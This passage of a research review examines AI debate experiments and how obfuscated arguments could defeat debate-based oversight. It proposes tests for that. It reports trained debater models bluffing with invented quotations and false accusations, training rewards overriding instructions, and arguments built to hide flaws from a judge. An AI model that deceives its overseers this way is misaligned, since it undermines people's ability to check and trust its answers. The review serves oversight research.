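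Extra rounds helped when the judge was weaker. Kenton and colleagues took away the judge's private reasoning and limited its answers to fewer than 50 words. Bob then relied mostly on bluffs, such as invented quotations and false claims that Alice had misread the problem. When Alice could reply, her accuracy nearly matched her accuracy with the normal judge and no reply. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from rebuttals, but they didn't train their debaters, so their critics had no reward for learning to bluff.

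Training rewards also overrode instructions. Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give wrong answers and Bob to confirm correct solutions, but in training Alice learned to solve the problems and Bob learned to attack correct solutions. This is weak evidence for the ideal condition that debaters want only to win, because training can override an instruction much more easily than a hidden aim that a model acquired earlier.

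Li and colleagues cite a method for training mathematical AI, by Shao and colleagues (2025), in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises that criticism. This resembles the chain of flaws, and flaws in those flaws, that led Irving and colleagues to propose debate. The second critic can catch invented objections like Bob's before they affect the reward. The method's use in large-scale training suggests that layered criticism is practical for proofs, but it doesn't show how often a clever false objection goes uncaught.

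### A first attempt at prover-estimator debate

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train models with prover-estimator debate. They used the QuALITY stories and Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. A stronger model replaced the human judge. In the main experiment, they updated Bob in every round of training and Alice in every fifth.

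Neither debater learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed at around 60 per cent, and Alice still behaved much like the untrained model. In a sample debate, the parts Alice proposed had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Bob gave each of them a probability near 50 per cent, although he could read the whole story.

Guan and Hou's experiment can't establish their conclusion that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale. They reason, correctly, that a game can reward honesty at equilibrium without giving a model a usable signal for learning it. But completeness assumes that Alice can break claims into stable parts and answer questions about them. These models couldn't, so the theorem doesn't predict that an honest Alice would have won. Guan and Hou themselves list small models and shallow trees among the likely reasons for the failure.

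Guan and Hou also changed Bob's goal. In the theorem, he aims only to reduce Alice's payoff, but they trained him to match the stronger model's verdicts on individual claims. Brown-Cohen and Irving had already warned that the protocol as written might be too restrictive for practical training, and suggested keeping its main features instead, such as Bob's freedom to be unsure where a mistake lies. The experiment does show that even a small test can be slow, since the largest model took four days to complete 120 rounds of training.

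### Could these experiments have revealed obfuscation?

We can check these designs against Irving's 2025 remark that later studies were "too underpowered in various ways" to detect obfuscated arguments. To detect one, researchers need arguments long enough to hide a flaw from both debaters, and the debaters must gain by writing such arguments. Researchers also have to record whether the opponent found the flaw, because they can't tell from the verdict alone why the honest side lost.

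| Experiment | Debaters | Why obfuscation would be hard to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, digits | Search program | No claim has parts |
| Michael and colleagues, stories | Students | Debaters can look up disputed passages |
| Elasky and colleagues, code and puzzles | Untrained models | Nothing rewards hiding a flaw |
| Carro and colleagues, little-known topics | Untrained models | Each side has only 300 words |
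| Kenton and colleagues, mathematics | Trained models | Bob can work out the final answer himself |
| Guan and Hou, stories | Models that barely learned | Shallow trees and no measure of obfuscation |

Irving's criticism applies to all of these designs, including those published after he made it. Some of the experiments are also too small to reliably detect a modest effect. If obfuscated arguments reduced judges' accuracy from 84 to 79 per cent, researchers would need about 940 debates in each group to have a good chance of detecting the drop. Carro and colleagues had about 100 judges in each experiment.

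However, running more debates wouldn't be enough to test whether debate can work in principle. Elasky and colleagues tested debate on plenty of programming problems, but their debaters had never had a reason to hide a flaw.

The result closest to obfuscation comes from a side experiment in which Kenton and colleagues trained Bob with the right answers. He learned to recognise wrong solutions, but when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth, he improved only slowly. This could be the problem Barnes described, in which a debater knows that an answer is wrong but can't show why. But Bob may have known exactly where the error was and faced a judge that was hard to persuade, which is the explanation Kenton and colleagues consider. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by having experts mark the first wrong step in each solution and asking Bob to name it.

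### Tests of single premises

Pfau's "proof advice" questions, which ask what theorem a textbook proof uses, are meant to test how often stable arguments exist. Researchers can check the answers against the textbook. Pfau chose these questions as a stand-in for research advice, such as which experiment to run next. He expects models trained on checkable problems to give usable answers to looser questions even without debate, so for him the practical issue is how many resources it takes to make those answers more reliable through debate.

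Researchers could measure this by calculating ρ for the best argument they find for each correct answer, although a better debater might find a more stable argument.

Brown-Cohen and Irving suggest another premise that researchers could test directly, which is that a judge can tell whether three pieces of evidence for a claim are independent. Researchers could give judges some sets of reports that share a source and some that don't, and count how often the judges notice a shared source. If people miss shared sources in simple cases, Alice shouldn't be able to make her arguments stable just by adding more evidence.

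The judges' blind spots need a separate test. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* raises the possibility that people keep making certain mistakes no matter how often someone corrects them. It describes a plan to train judges on questions with known answers and then rely on them in harder, less familiar fields. Researchers can test whether the training carries over by training judges in one field and measuring their accuracy in another where the answers are also known.

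Guan and Hou propose testing the components of prover-estimator debate before training the debaters together. Researchers would first check that the verdicts on the final claims are consistent. They would then measure whether the parts Alice breaks a claim into support that claim, and train Bob to give accurate probabilities on a fixed set of examples. They would add deep trees with hidden flaws only once joint training is stable. This order would have shown early that their models couldn't break claims down.

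Researchers can start testing for obfuscation without any training. They could plant one error in each of several arguments, of 10, 100 and 1,000 steps, and ask a model whether the conclusion is true and which step is flawed. If the model keeps recognising false conclusions but misidentifies the flawed step more often as the arguments get longer, then Bob has the weakness that obfuscated arguments exploit. This test would not show whether Alice could learn to exploit it, because the researchers know where they planted the error, whereas nobody knows where the error is in an obfuscated argument.
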